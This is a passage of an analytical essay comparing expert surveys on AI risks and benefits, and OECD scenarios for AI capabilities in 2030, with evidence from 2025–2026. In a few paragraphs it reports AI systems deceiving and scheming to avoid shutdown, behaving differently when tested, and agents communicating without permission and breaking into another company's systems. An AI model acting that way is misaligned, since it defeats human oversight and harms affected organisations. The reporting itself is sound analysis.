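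An average also depends on who is in the group. If specialists in catastrophic risk rate loss of control at 9 and everyone else rates it at 5, the mean is 6 with 15 specialists among 60 members and 7 with 30. The Expert Group was unusually diverse for a body of this kind, but diversity doesn't determine how many people of each view it should include. Publishing the scores by members' backgrounds would have shown how much the group's makeup affected the averages.

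Some members suspected a bias towards familiar ideas such as AI safety, which might explain its strong early scores and why risks in general scored somewhat higher than benefits. The higher scores for risks might also reflect the question, because the OECD asked how important it was that *governments* focus on each item. Companies already have a good reason to pursue higher productivity, so a member could expect AI to do far more good than harm and still think that governments should spend most of their time on the harm.

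The secretariat removed this difference by choosing ten benefits and ten risks. If it had chosen 20 items in proportion to the 21 benefits and 38 risks that remained in June 2024, about seven would have been benefits and thirteen would have been risks. Taking the scores into account would probably have widened the gap, because risks scored higher. The equal lists therefore can't show that the experts considered benefits and risks equally important. A proportional list wouldn't have measured the true balance of AI's benefits and risks either, because the number of items depends on how finely someone divides them. For example, surveillance and loss of privacy could be counted as one risk or two.

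The survey also gave little information about how fast changes might come. Several years of gradual job losses would give a government time to retrain people, while the same losses in one year might not, and a single importance score cannot distinguish between the two cases. Members raised this in September 2023, and the OECD said it would study time horizons in its forecasting work. They also suggested repeating the survey to see whether opinions had changed, and the OECD agreed only to consider doing so. The final report came out about fifteen months after the survey opened, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

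### Work since 2024

On the day the report appeared, the group's members were already discussing a survey on a narrower subject, thresholds for advanced AI. A threshold is a level of risk, capability or computing power above which extra rules apply. According to the OECD summary, 166 people from the OECD's wider network of experts answered the survey, and 45 took part in a public consultation. Respondents agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes need different thresholds. They also said that nobody has reliable methods for estimating many of the risks that a threshold would limit.

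At the same meeting, members again discussed disagreement and wanted a clear process for handling it. One suggested publishing the distribution of experts' answers instead of seeking consensus. This was a good idea and fairly easy to carry out, since the secretariat had calculated the variance for every item in the first survey.

The group also considered three projects for 2025: on AI agents, on "red lines" for high-risk industries and on safety by design. Members preferred to concentrate on scenarios. By the next meeting, in March 2025, the plan was to have sub-groups lead two studies, one on AI agents and one on future AI capabilities, according to the OECD (2025) summary.

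The group began its work on agents by discussing how to define them. Some members argued that AI systems had always pursued objectives and that the important change was their new ability to send emails or modify files. Another member doubted that "agentic AI" was a coherent category. An Anthropic employee demonstrated the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, which analysed legislation and drafted the kind of emails congressional staff write. Members worried about errors building up over a long series of steps and about whether users or developers would be liable for what an agent did.

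For the study of capabilities, Schönstein proposed four scenarios, from a plateau to transformative advances. Several members objected that the scenarios differed only in how far AI progressed, and that politics, economics and the reliability of AI systems would matter as much. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be impossible to compare. The suggested compromise was to start with technical capabilities and add the rest later. Members also questioned the target year of 2035, because AI might advance very quickly and policymakers needed to know what could happen by 2030.

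The proposal included an assessment of each scenario's likelihood. The paper Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 has four scenarios and uses the earlier date, but gives no probabilities.

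## The UN survey of 348 experts on AI risks

In the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, 348 experts from 68 countries rated their concern about 14 areas of harm from AI. The office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the survey from 13 to 25 May 2024 for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. It covered only the next 18 months and had at least five times as many respondents as the OECD's survey. The experts worried most about damage to information, such as disinformation, and least about AI systems acting or interacting in ways nobody intended.

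Experts mainly rated a ready-made list of harms, although the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI calls the survey "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". The term "horizon scanning" better fits a few open questions, including one about which emerging trends might affect AI risks in the most surprising or significant ways.

### The respondents and the questions

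The envoy's office invited people that it or the Advisory Body knew, including participants in the "deep dives". While the survey was open, the office added experts from regions that often have little say in debates about AI, using referrals from early respondents and regional networks. Referrals reach people a central list would miss, but respondents tend to recommend people they know, who may think as they do.

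Half the respondents (175) were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which covers western Europe plus Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States. The other 173 came from the rest of the world. Men made up about 55% of each half, so differences between the two halves' answers do not simply reflect different shares of men and women.

The sample was less balanced within each half. The United States had 72 respondents, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 30 and Eastern Europe had 13. Many of the non-Western respondents lived in the West, so counting by residence raises the Western share to 57%. About three quarters of all respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, and 127 had experience training or developing it.

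Respondents first judged whether technical change and the adoption of AI would speed up or slow down over the next 18 months, compared with the previous three. They then rated their concern that harms would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread", overall and in each of the 14 areas, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Read literally, this question is about change, so an expert who thought biased hiring software was already doing great damage and would keep doing the same amount should have answered 1. Some respondents probably rated how bad each harm was instead.

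### What the experts expected

Among respondents, 74% expected technical change to accelerate and 89% expected adoption to accelerate. Nobody expected adoption to slow down. The survey also found that 71% were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would grow. Half said their concern had risen in the previous three months, and almost nobody said it had fallen.

The table gives the share who were concerned or very concerned about each area, followed by the average ratings.

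| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Western average | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
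| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Intellectual property violations | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

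The questionnaire gave loss of human control and deceptive or manipulative behaviour by agents as examples of unintended autonomous actions. It listed autonomous weapons under armed conflict. Its examples of unintended interactions were a sudden economic crash and trading systems that collude. These two categories are narrower and more technical than "damage to information integrity", which may have lowered their ratings.

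Another open question was about who might suffer most. Of the 188 people who gave a usable answer, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities. Respondents also often mentioned children, women, young people, creative workers and people in jobs that AI could automate. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used these answers to argue that governments should look at who is vulnerable to AI and where, instead of only ranking risks.

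### Differences between groups

The Advisory Body also concluded that international discussions need people from every region, or they could miss the concerns of part of humanity. The regional results support this only partly. Both halves of the sample put the same four areas at the top and the same two at the bottom. Even if the two halves had identical views, chance would often have produced a gap of 0.1 between their averages and occasionally one above 0.2. Several gaps in the table are no larger than that.

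The gap on autonomous action is harder to explain by chance. Non-Western respondents rated this risk about a third of a point higher, and they also worried much more about inaccurate information in critical fields, such as a wrong diagnosis from a medical AI system. One possible explanation is that countries with few doctors have more to lose from a bad diagnostic tool, but the survey did not test this.

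Dividing the world into the West and everyone else also hides large differences among non-Western regions. African respondents gave the use of AI in armed conflict an average rating of 4.45, and those from Latin America and the Caribbean gave it 4.43. Respondents from Asia and the Pacific gave it 3.93, below the Western average.

Concern differed more by gender than by region in most areas. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 areas, with the widest gaps on human rights violations (4.12 for women, 3.49 for men) and discrimination (4.21 and 3.61). Men were slightly more concerned about armed conflict than about information integrity.

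Technical experience mattered less. Respondents who had trained or developed AI rated unintended autonomous action only 0.08 points lower than everyone else, so the low rating for this risk doesn't seem to come from having so many lawyers and policy specialists in the sample. Respondents with this experience were also slightly less likely to expect technical change to accelerate (71% against 76%), but more likely to expect faster adoption (94% against 87%).

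### How the sample and the horizon shape the ranking

Information integrity came first partly because half the respondents were Western. If w is the Western share of the sample, the average ratings of the top two areas are:

Information integrity: 4.28w + 4.13(1 − w)

Armed conflict: 4.03w + 4.20(1 − w)

Information integrity and armed conflict score equally when the Western group's share of the sample, w, is about 0.22. In the actual sample w was 0.50, which put information integrity ahead by 4.21 to 4.12. The Western group has 29 of the UN's 193 member states, or 15%. With that share, armed conflict would have come first by 4.17 to 4.15. A lead of 0.02 is far too small to be meaningful, but the headline ranking isn't meaningful either, because it depends on how many invitations went to each country.

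A different balance of Western and non-Western respondents would not have changed the ranking of the two lowest areas. Even with no Western respondents, unintended autonomous action would have scored 3.28, well below harm to workers at 3.54. More respondents from particular regions could have raised unintended autonomous action a little. It scored 3.33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, above intellectual property violations at 3.23, and 3.31 in Asia and the Pacific, above environmental harm at 3.23.

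The 18-month horizon probably did more to keep both areas near the bottom. Suppose a respondent in May 2024 was 95% sure that disinformation would get worse by November 2025, and put the chance of a disaster caused by AI agents at 1% over the same period and 20% over ten years. She could honestly have answered "very concerned" about disinformation and "slightly concerned" about agents. If the envoy's office had asked her about 2034, she could have put agents first with the same beliefs, because a disaster would be so much worse.

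A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a longer period and asked about severity directly. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The experts estimated how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they expected the most severe harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

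For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

This suggests that the horizon and the wording matter a lot, but different people answered the two surveys, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. The closest match to the UN's "unintended autonomous actions" is AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, which was not among the top five either. False information ranked high in both surveys. Isolating the effect of the horizon would require asking the same experts about both 18 months and ten years.

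A separate UN survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries covered preparedness, which the Pulse Check left out. Participants named the global risks that mattered most and those that international institutions were least ready for. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the harmful effects of AI and other frontier technologies were on both lists. Knowing both is arguably more useful to a government deciding where to spend money than knowing only how concerned people are.

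### What happened by November 2025

The 18 months ended in the second half of November 2025, but most of the answers still can't be scored, because "very concerned" might mean a 5% chance of a disaster to one person and a 90% chance of a nuisance to another. The 78% for information integrity is the share of respondents who chose one of the top two ratings, not a probability, so it can't be used in the Brier formula.

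The answers about pace are easier to check, because respondents chose a direction and the question set a period. Checking them still requires a measure of pace, which the envoy's office did not specify. One possible measure of technical change is the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months from 2024. Over 18 months, it would grow to about 6 times its starting value at the slower rate and about 23 times at the faster rate.

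By that measure, the 74% who expected acceleration look right. But respondents were comparing the future with February to May 2024, and the faster trend may already have begun by then. If so, the 21% who expected the pace to stay the same were arguably right.

The evidence on adoption is clearer. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Monthly growth rose from about 10 million users to about 45 million. ChatGPT is only one product, and the survey question also covered businesses and governments, but it would be hard to find a measure on which the 89% were wrong.

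Some written answers also held up well. Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six said AI agents could have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. By March 2025, the OECD's expert group was already discussing the risks of agents.

The evidence on the harms themselves is mixed. Meta reported that during the major elections of 2024, AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on elections, politics and social topics. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only a small part of what people post. Still, the figure is evidence that the most feared harm did not become much worse in the first part of the period.

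The concern about deliberate misuse looks better founded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It is hard to say which of the survey's 14 ratings this supports, because the hackers were apparently not "non-state actors" and the example for harmful use by states was mass surveillance. The survey also had no separate entry for cyberattacks, the first risk on the OECD's list.

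The low rating for autonomous action was defensible for this period, when much of the evidence of AI systems deceiving people or resisting control came from laboratory tests. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* describes cases from the UN Scientific Panel's July 2026 report in which AI systems lied and schemed to avoid being shut down. Some systems recognised that researchers were testing them and behaved more cautiously until the test ended.

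That rating looks much worse as a guide to 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated without permission and broke into another company's systems, which combined the two areas that worried the experts least. The question covered only the period to November 2025, so this does not make their answers wrong. But a government still using the ranking eight months later would have been preparing for the wrong risks. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had suggested an annual survey of risks, which would have let respondents change their answers.

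### The Opportunity Scan

The envoy's office ran a companion survey on AI's benefits from 9 to 21 August 2024. It invited more than 1,000 people, partly through the networks of the UN's telecommunications and trade agencies. Replies came from 121 people in 38 countries, a response rate of at most 12%. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report on 19 September, less than a month after the survey closed.

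Respondents rated how much AI was already contributing to scientific discovery, economic activity and 14 of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover areas such as health, education and poverty. They then rated how much they expected it to contribute over the next three years. A rating of 1 meant no positive impact, 3 a positive impact, 4 a major one and 5 a transformative one. The 78 respondents who knew about conditions in poorer countries gave separate ratings for those countries.

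| Expected contribution over three years | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Economic activity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Health | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Education | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Gender equality | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Reduced inequality | 1.53 | 1.47 |

Respondents expected more from AI in richer countries, including upper-middle-income ones, in every area. More than half attributed the gap between countries partly to a lack of basics such as infrastructure and domestic policy. About two thirds thought AI would do nothing to reduce inequality in either group of countries, while the OECD's experts had listed less poverty and inequality among the ten most important benefits. The two results are compatible, because a benefit can be important for governments to pursue and still be unlikely without their help.

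These were fairly modest hopes for a group that the UN had recruited partly through its AI for Good meeting. But respondents could report only benefits, so someone who expected AI to make inequality much worse had to choose "no positive impact", the same answer as someone who expected no effect. Comparing the scan with the Pulse Check also can't show whether experts were more hopeful than worried, because the scan measured expected effects over three years and the Pulse Check measured concern over 18 months.

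Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents rated AI's contribution to science in richer countries at 3.31 so far and 3.25 for the next three years, which would mean they expected no further progress. Yet when asked by when a major positive impact was likely, about 70% chose a date within three years or said it was already happening. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggests that the wording may explain the difference, since the question about dates defined "likely" as a chance of 50% or more.

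That question comes closest to a forecast in either survey, because it has both a probability and a date. Far fewer respondents, 28%, expected a major impact on science in poorer countries within three years. For the Sustainable Development Goals, 46% expected a major impact within three years in richer countries and 21% in poorer ones. About four in ten thought a major impact on the goals in poorer countries was at least ten years away.

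In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. The award gave some support to the optimists about science, mainly those who had said that a major impact was already occurring, because it recognised work that was several years old. The three-year answers can be scored in August 2027. Whoever scores them will have to decide what counts as "major", preferably before looking at the results.

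## The OECD's four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030

The OECD's working paper of 3 February 2026 is about what AI systems may be able to do, whereas the surveys recorded what experts worried about or hoped for. Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They consider all four plausible, a range that runs from roughly the AI of 2025 to systems that surpass people at almost everything. Their evidence stops in October 2025, so more than a year of later results can be compared with the scenarios.

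### From evidence to scenarios

The scenarios rest mainly on published research and interviews with nine experts. Hobbs and colleagues asked each expert eight questions, including how well AI would perform at its best in 2030, what it would still be unable to do reliably, and when, if ever, it would outperform people at most tasks with little or no human help. They also extrapolated past trends, mainly to make the scenarios more concrete.

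The experts expected quick progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks with plenty of good data. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity and long-term planning, and in open-ended work with results that are hard to check. They disagreed about whether better reasoning on short problems would carry over to long plans in a changing environment.

Much of the uncertainty concerns scaling. Developers train a model by using large amounts of data and computing power, or compute, to adjust its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Models have improved fairly predictably as parameters, data and compute increased. Each year since 2010, the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled, while data has grown 2.6-fold and parameters 2.4-fold. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this growth could continue until 2030, allowing a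 training run with 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a run might need 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the roughly 20 then used by all data centres in the United States.

However, more compute may not keep producing the same improvement. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per word of output as an updated GPT-4o, but users did not prefer it in blind comparisons. It still scored much better on several tests, and many users may not ask questions that would reveal the difference.

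Developers have also begun to rely on reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with known answers, and the training rewards reasoning that reaches the right one. This works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the answer, and the gains may not spread far beyond them. It is also unclear whether AI systems will become capable of continual learning, which means improving with experience as a new employee does. The systems of 2025 learned little from use after their release. They could keep notes or process several novels' worth of text at once, but they often overlooked the relevant part.

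The final major uncertainty is how much AI will speed up its own development. The evidence in 2025 was contradictory. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that coding assistants helped developers complete 26% more tasks, and another trial measured a gain of about 30%. But a further trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% on work they knew well, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

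### Nine scales of ability

Hobbs and colleagues describe the result of each scenario using the OECD's AI capability indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the indicators, and the OECD released a trial version in mid-2025 with scores for the best AI systems of late 2024.

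| Indicator | What it covers | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning through several steps | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Producing valuable, new and surprising work | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
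| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and recalling information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting complex scenes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

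The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and no formula connects them to the trends. They are also quite coarse. The slower progress and continued progress scenarios have the same scores for language and social interaction, so a government that tracked only those two scales could not tell the scenarios apart. A single score can also hide large differences within an ability. AI scored 3 for knowledge, learning and memory because it was excellent at retrieving information and very poor at learning continually.

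The starting scores were already out of date when the paper came out. The tables give changes "from 2025" but measure them from the late 2024 scores. During 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and at the world finals of a university programming contest. The stalled scenario is supposed to hold AI at its 2025 level, so its score of 2 for problem solving was probably too low from the start.

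### What happens in each scenario

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, though easier to use and part of more products. They still make up facts, lose track of long tasks and need detailed instructions. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Progress could stall because scaling stops working, investment collapses, or governments halt development on purpose or by accident. The compute used to train models to reason was also growing tenfold a year, which could hardly continue beyond 2026 because it would reach the total compute available for training. The case against a stall is that researchers will probably find at least some better methods in five years, and that even disappointing returns from scaling add up. A complete halt would require nearly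 everything to go wrong, so this scenario is the hardest to defend on the paper's own evidence.

In this scenario, progress slows but AI still becomes much better by 2030. Systems do research-level reasoning in mathematics and science and complete well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days, but people still define the tasks and review important decisions. Robots work mostly in warehouses, laboratories and other controlled places. The historical comparison is antibiotic research, which produced many discoveries between the 1940s and 1960s before the easy ones ran out. AI progress could slow because each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models has needed about 100 times the compute of the last, and because AI-generated text on the web could spoil the data for later models. The evidence against a slowdown is that the five American companies with the largest investment budgets were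 on course to spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, though this spending reflects what investors expected and is weaker evidence than actual results.

In the third scenario, AI capabilities improve as much from 2025 to 2030 as they did in the previous five years. AI systems carry out many entirely digital professional projects that would take a person about a month, while people set the goals and limits. The systems imitate learning on the job through large stores of notes and frequent retraining. Robots can do some complex work outside factories. Hobbs and colleagues compare this pace of progress with Moore's law, under which the power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades. The supporting evidence is that scaling had worked over many orders of magnitude and still had room to grow, but more scaling may not fix weak continual learning, poor self-monitoring or a lack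 of originality.

In the accelerating progress scenario, AI reaches human level on most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. Systems pursue broad strategic goals, revise them when circumstances change and keep learning new skills. Robots improve a great deal but mostly remain behind people. The OECD compares this scenario to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially as new methods replaced old ones. AI helps speed up its own development by writing code, producing training data and finding better algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has already improved algorithms used in AI systems. But faster coding might not help much if developers lack the compute for experiments or the energy to run it, and new ideas may become harder to find.

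Each main scenario assumes that different abilities keep improving at their current relative speeds. Hobbs and colleagues relax that assumption in two variants of each scenario.

| Variant | Main scenario | Changes in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| Simple AI agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| Simple robots | Slows | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 3 |
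| Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction falls to 2, problem solving and memory to 3 |
| Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence to 2 |
| Artificial general intelligence | Accelerates | All nine scores are 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence are 5, the other seven above 5 |

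The variants are useful because one missing ability can matter a lot. A forgetful AI system could write good reports but not remember a month later why the client rejected the first one. It would also be worse at social interaction, because people expect colleagues to remember them.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the last two variants in the least detail and call them speculative. AGI requires only that robots catch up with the cognitive abilities in the accelerating scenario. In one version of superintelligence, AI does the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately and on a larger scale. In the other, it does work that people can't do at all. Both versions are rated "above 5". Because the scale stops at human ability, it can show that AI has passed people but not by how much, which limits its use for describing superintelligence.

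### The task-length calculation

The annex on trends quantifies the scenarios using task length, the time a human expert needs for a task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, it starts from the 137-minute task length of OpenAI's GPT-5 and uses a doubling time of seven months.

One sentence in the annex gives GPT-5's score as 217 minutes. This is presumably a mistake, since tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's score for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The annex's table also gives 137, and only that number reproduces the published results.

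After n doublings, the task length in minutes is

L = 137 × 2ⁿ

and each scenario has its own rule for n.

If progress stalls, there is only one more doubling, to 274 minutes (4 hours 34 minutes), which the paper rounds down to 4 hours.

If progress continues, task length doubles every seven months. The published result for mid-2030 is consistent with eight doublings over 56 months, which would increase the task length from 137 minutes to 137 × 256 = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days.

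If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The first takes 7 months, the second 9.1, the third 11.8 and the fourth 15.4, so four doublings take about 43 months. A fifth would take another 20, and only part of it fits into the 56 months. In general, n doublings take

t = 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3

months. Setting t to 56 gives n ≈ 4.66 and a task length of about 3,470 minutes, or 2.4 days. The paper gives 2 days.

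If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that

t = 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

At 56 months, n is about 15.3 and the task length is roughly 90,000 hours, or 45 years of full-time work. The paper reports only "more than 1 month" because Hobbs and colleagues think task length stops being a useful measure beyond that point. Some cutoff is needed because the formula fits an infinite number of doublings into 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, and so predicts infinitely long tasks in the summer of 2031.

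A "day" in these results means 24 hours of work, not a working day, so the results look much smaller than they are. The paper treats a month as 43,830 minutes, the length of an average calendar month.

| Scenario | Published result for mid-2030 | Hours of work | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4 hours | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Slows | 2 days | 58 | 7 |
| Continues | 24 days | 585 | 73 |
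| Accelerates | More than 1 month | More than 730 | More than 91 |

In the calculation, a "2 days" job that starts on Monday takes until the middle of the following week, though an official reading the figure will probably imagine that it ends on Tuesday. The "24 days" of the continuing scenario are about three and a half months of full-time work, although the scenario's text describes tasks that take people "roughly a month".

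The choice of doubling time matters even more. Hobbs and colleagues used METR's longer-term figure of seven months rather than its four-month figure for the period from 2024. With a four-month doubling time and no acceleration, the continuing scenario would pass their one-month limit in summer 2028. They do show the effect of changing the rate of acceleration, which they call relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, while a rate of 3% would delay it to 2034.

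The annex repeats the exercise for six other kinds of task, with less data. Doubling times range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving without human intervention. For using a computer to achieve a specific goal, the length of task AI can handle starts at 1.8 minutes and reaches more than a month by 2030 if progress continues. That projection requires more than 14 consecutive doublings, so it is a very rough guide at best.

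### The scenarios and the AI of late 2026

By November 2026, 13 months into the 56-month period, the rules for slower, continued and accelerating progress give task lengths of 7.4, 8.3 and 8.8 hours. The three scenarios are hard to tell apart this early, but the best systems' task lengths were far above all of them.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is about four and a half times the task length that the accelerating scenario implies for November. It is also more than two thirds of the 58 hours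 that the slower scenario reaches in 2030, and at the current pace AI would reach 58 hours in about two months.

The measurements have large errors, but probably not large enough to change this result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A task length measured as a 40-hour working week could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours is about twice the figure for the accelerating progress scenario.

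METR has also changed its set of tasks since it tested GPT-5, so scores on the new set aren't strictly comparable with GPT-5's 137 minutes. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and the November update added much longer ones.

Doubling a task's length doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, so models could pass through that range quickly. Above that range, each doubling added roughly the same amount of difficulty. GPT-5 was already past the easy range, so that range can't explain the growth since then.

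All these lengths also refer to a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the length at 80% success is five to ten times shorter, so a working week would become half a day to a day. That is a big difference for anyone who wants to hand over a job without checking it.

AI has progressed at least as fast in mathematics. According to the OECD paper, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94% by September 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and put the proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to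 build scientific understanding* (2026). By comparison, AI in the stalled scenario can do "some university level mathematics" in 2030.

The stalled scenario is therefore wrong, because AI would remain far above the level it describes even if progress stopped tomorrow. AI has also overtaken the slower scenario in mathematics, where it already does the research-level work expected for 2030, and has very nearly done so in software. Progress could still slow down, but AI would end up well above the 2030 level that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Their account of slow progress in robotics may still be right.

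The choice between continued and accelerating progress is less clear, because it depends on the baseline. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a sharp acceleration from the seven months in the OECD paper, but roughly matches the four months that METR found from 2024. If the 3.6-month rate holds, AI will reach the 585 hours of the continuing scenario around January 2028, two and a half years early.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also supports acceleration. METR spent several months investigating how much AI speeds up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Researchers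 at both organisations remain quite unsure how to interpret the evidence, and outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI speeding up AI research is the mechanism in the OECD's fourth (accelerating) scenario, and it appeared much earlier than the contradictory trials of 2025 suggested. Anthropic's formal threshold for it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) thinks the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. Neither statement means that AI has reached human level across all cognitive abilities, which the scenario describes for 2030.

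### Where the evidence is still thin

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's tests cover only programming and AI research. These tests are good evidence about problem solving but much weaker evidence about most of the other indicators.

The results for metacognition conflict. A system that finishes a week-long task must notice and correct many of its own mistakes, so the old score of 2 is surely out of date. But METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

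Creativity is similarly hard to rate, and an evaluator could defend either a 3 or a 4. A proof of an old conjecture is new, valuable and probably surprising, which meets much of the OECD's definition. But the definition also includes judging the quality of one's own work, and the useless tests suggest that models are still bad at this when a computer can't check the work for them.

Software tests and proofs do not measure whether a system can remember a colleague, learn a job over several months, read social cues or fold a shirt. Progress on social interaction, continual learning, vision and the two physical scales could therefore be fast or slow without affecting the measurements above. Digital-only AI fits the new evidence about as well as the main scenario of continued progress, because the two differ only on abilities that METR did not test.

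The variant in which AI is a narrow tool, which a sceptic might prefer, fits the evidence only in part. Hobbs and colleagues expected such tools to improve at coding and theorem proving but fail to generalise, and the weak results on judgement fit that quite well. But AI in this variant also can't connect tasks to reach a larger goal over a longer period, whereas systems that finish a week's work can do this, at least in software.

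### Whether four plausible futures help a ministry

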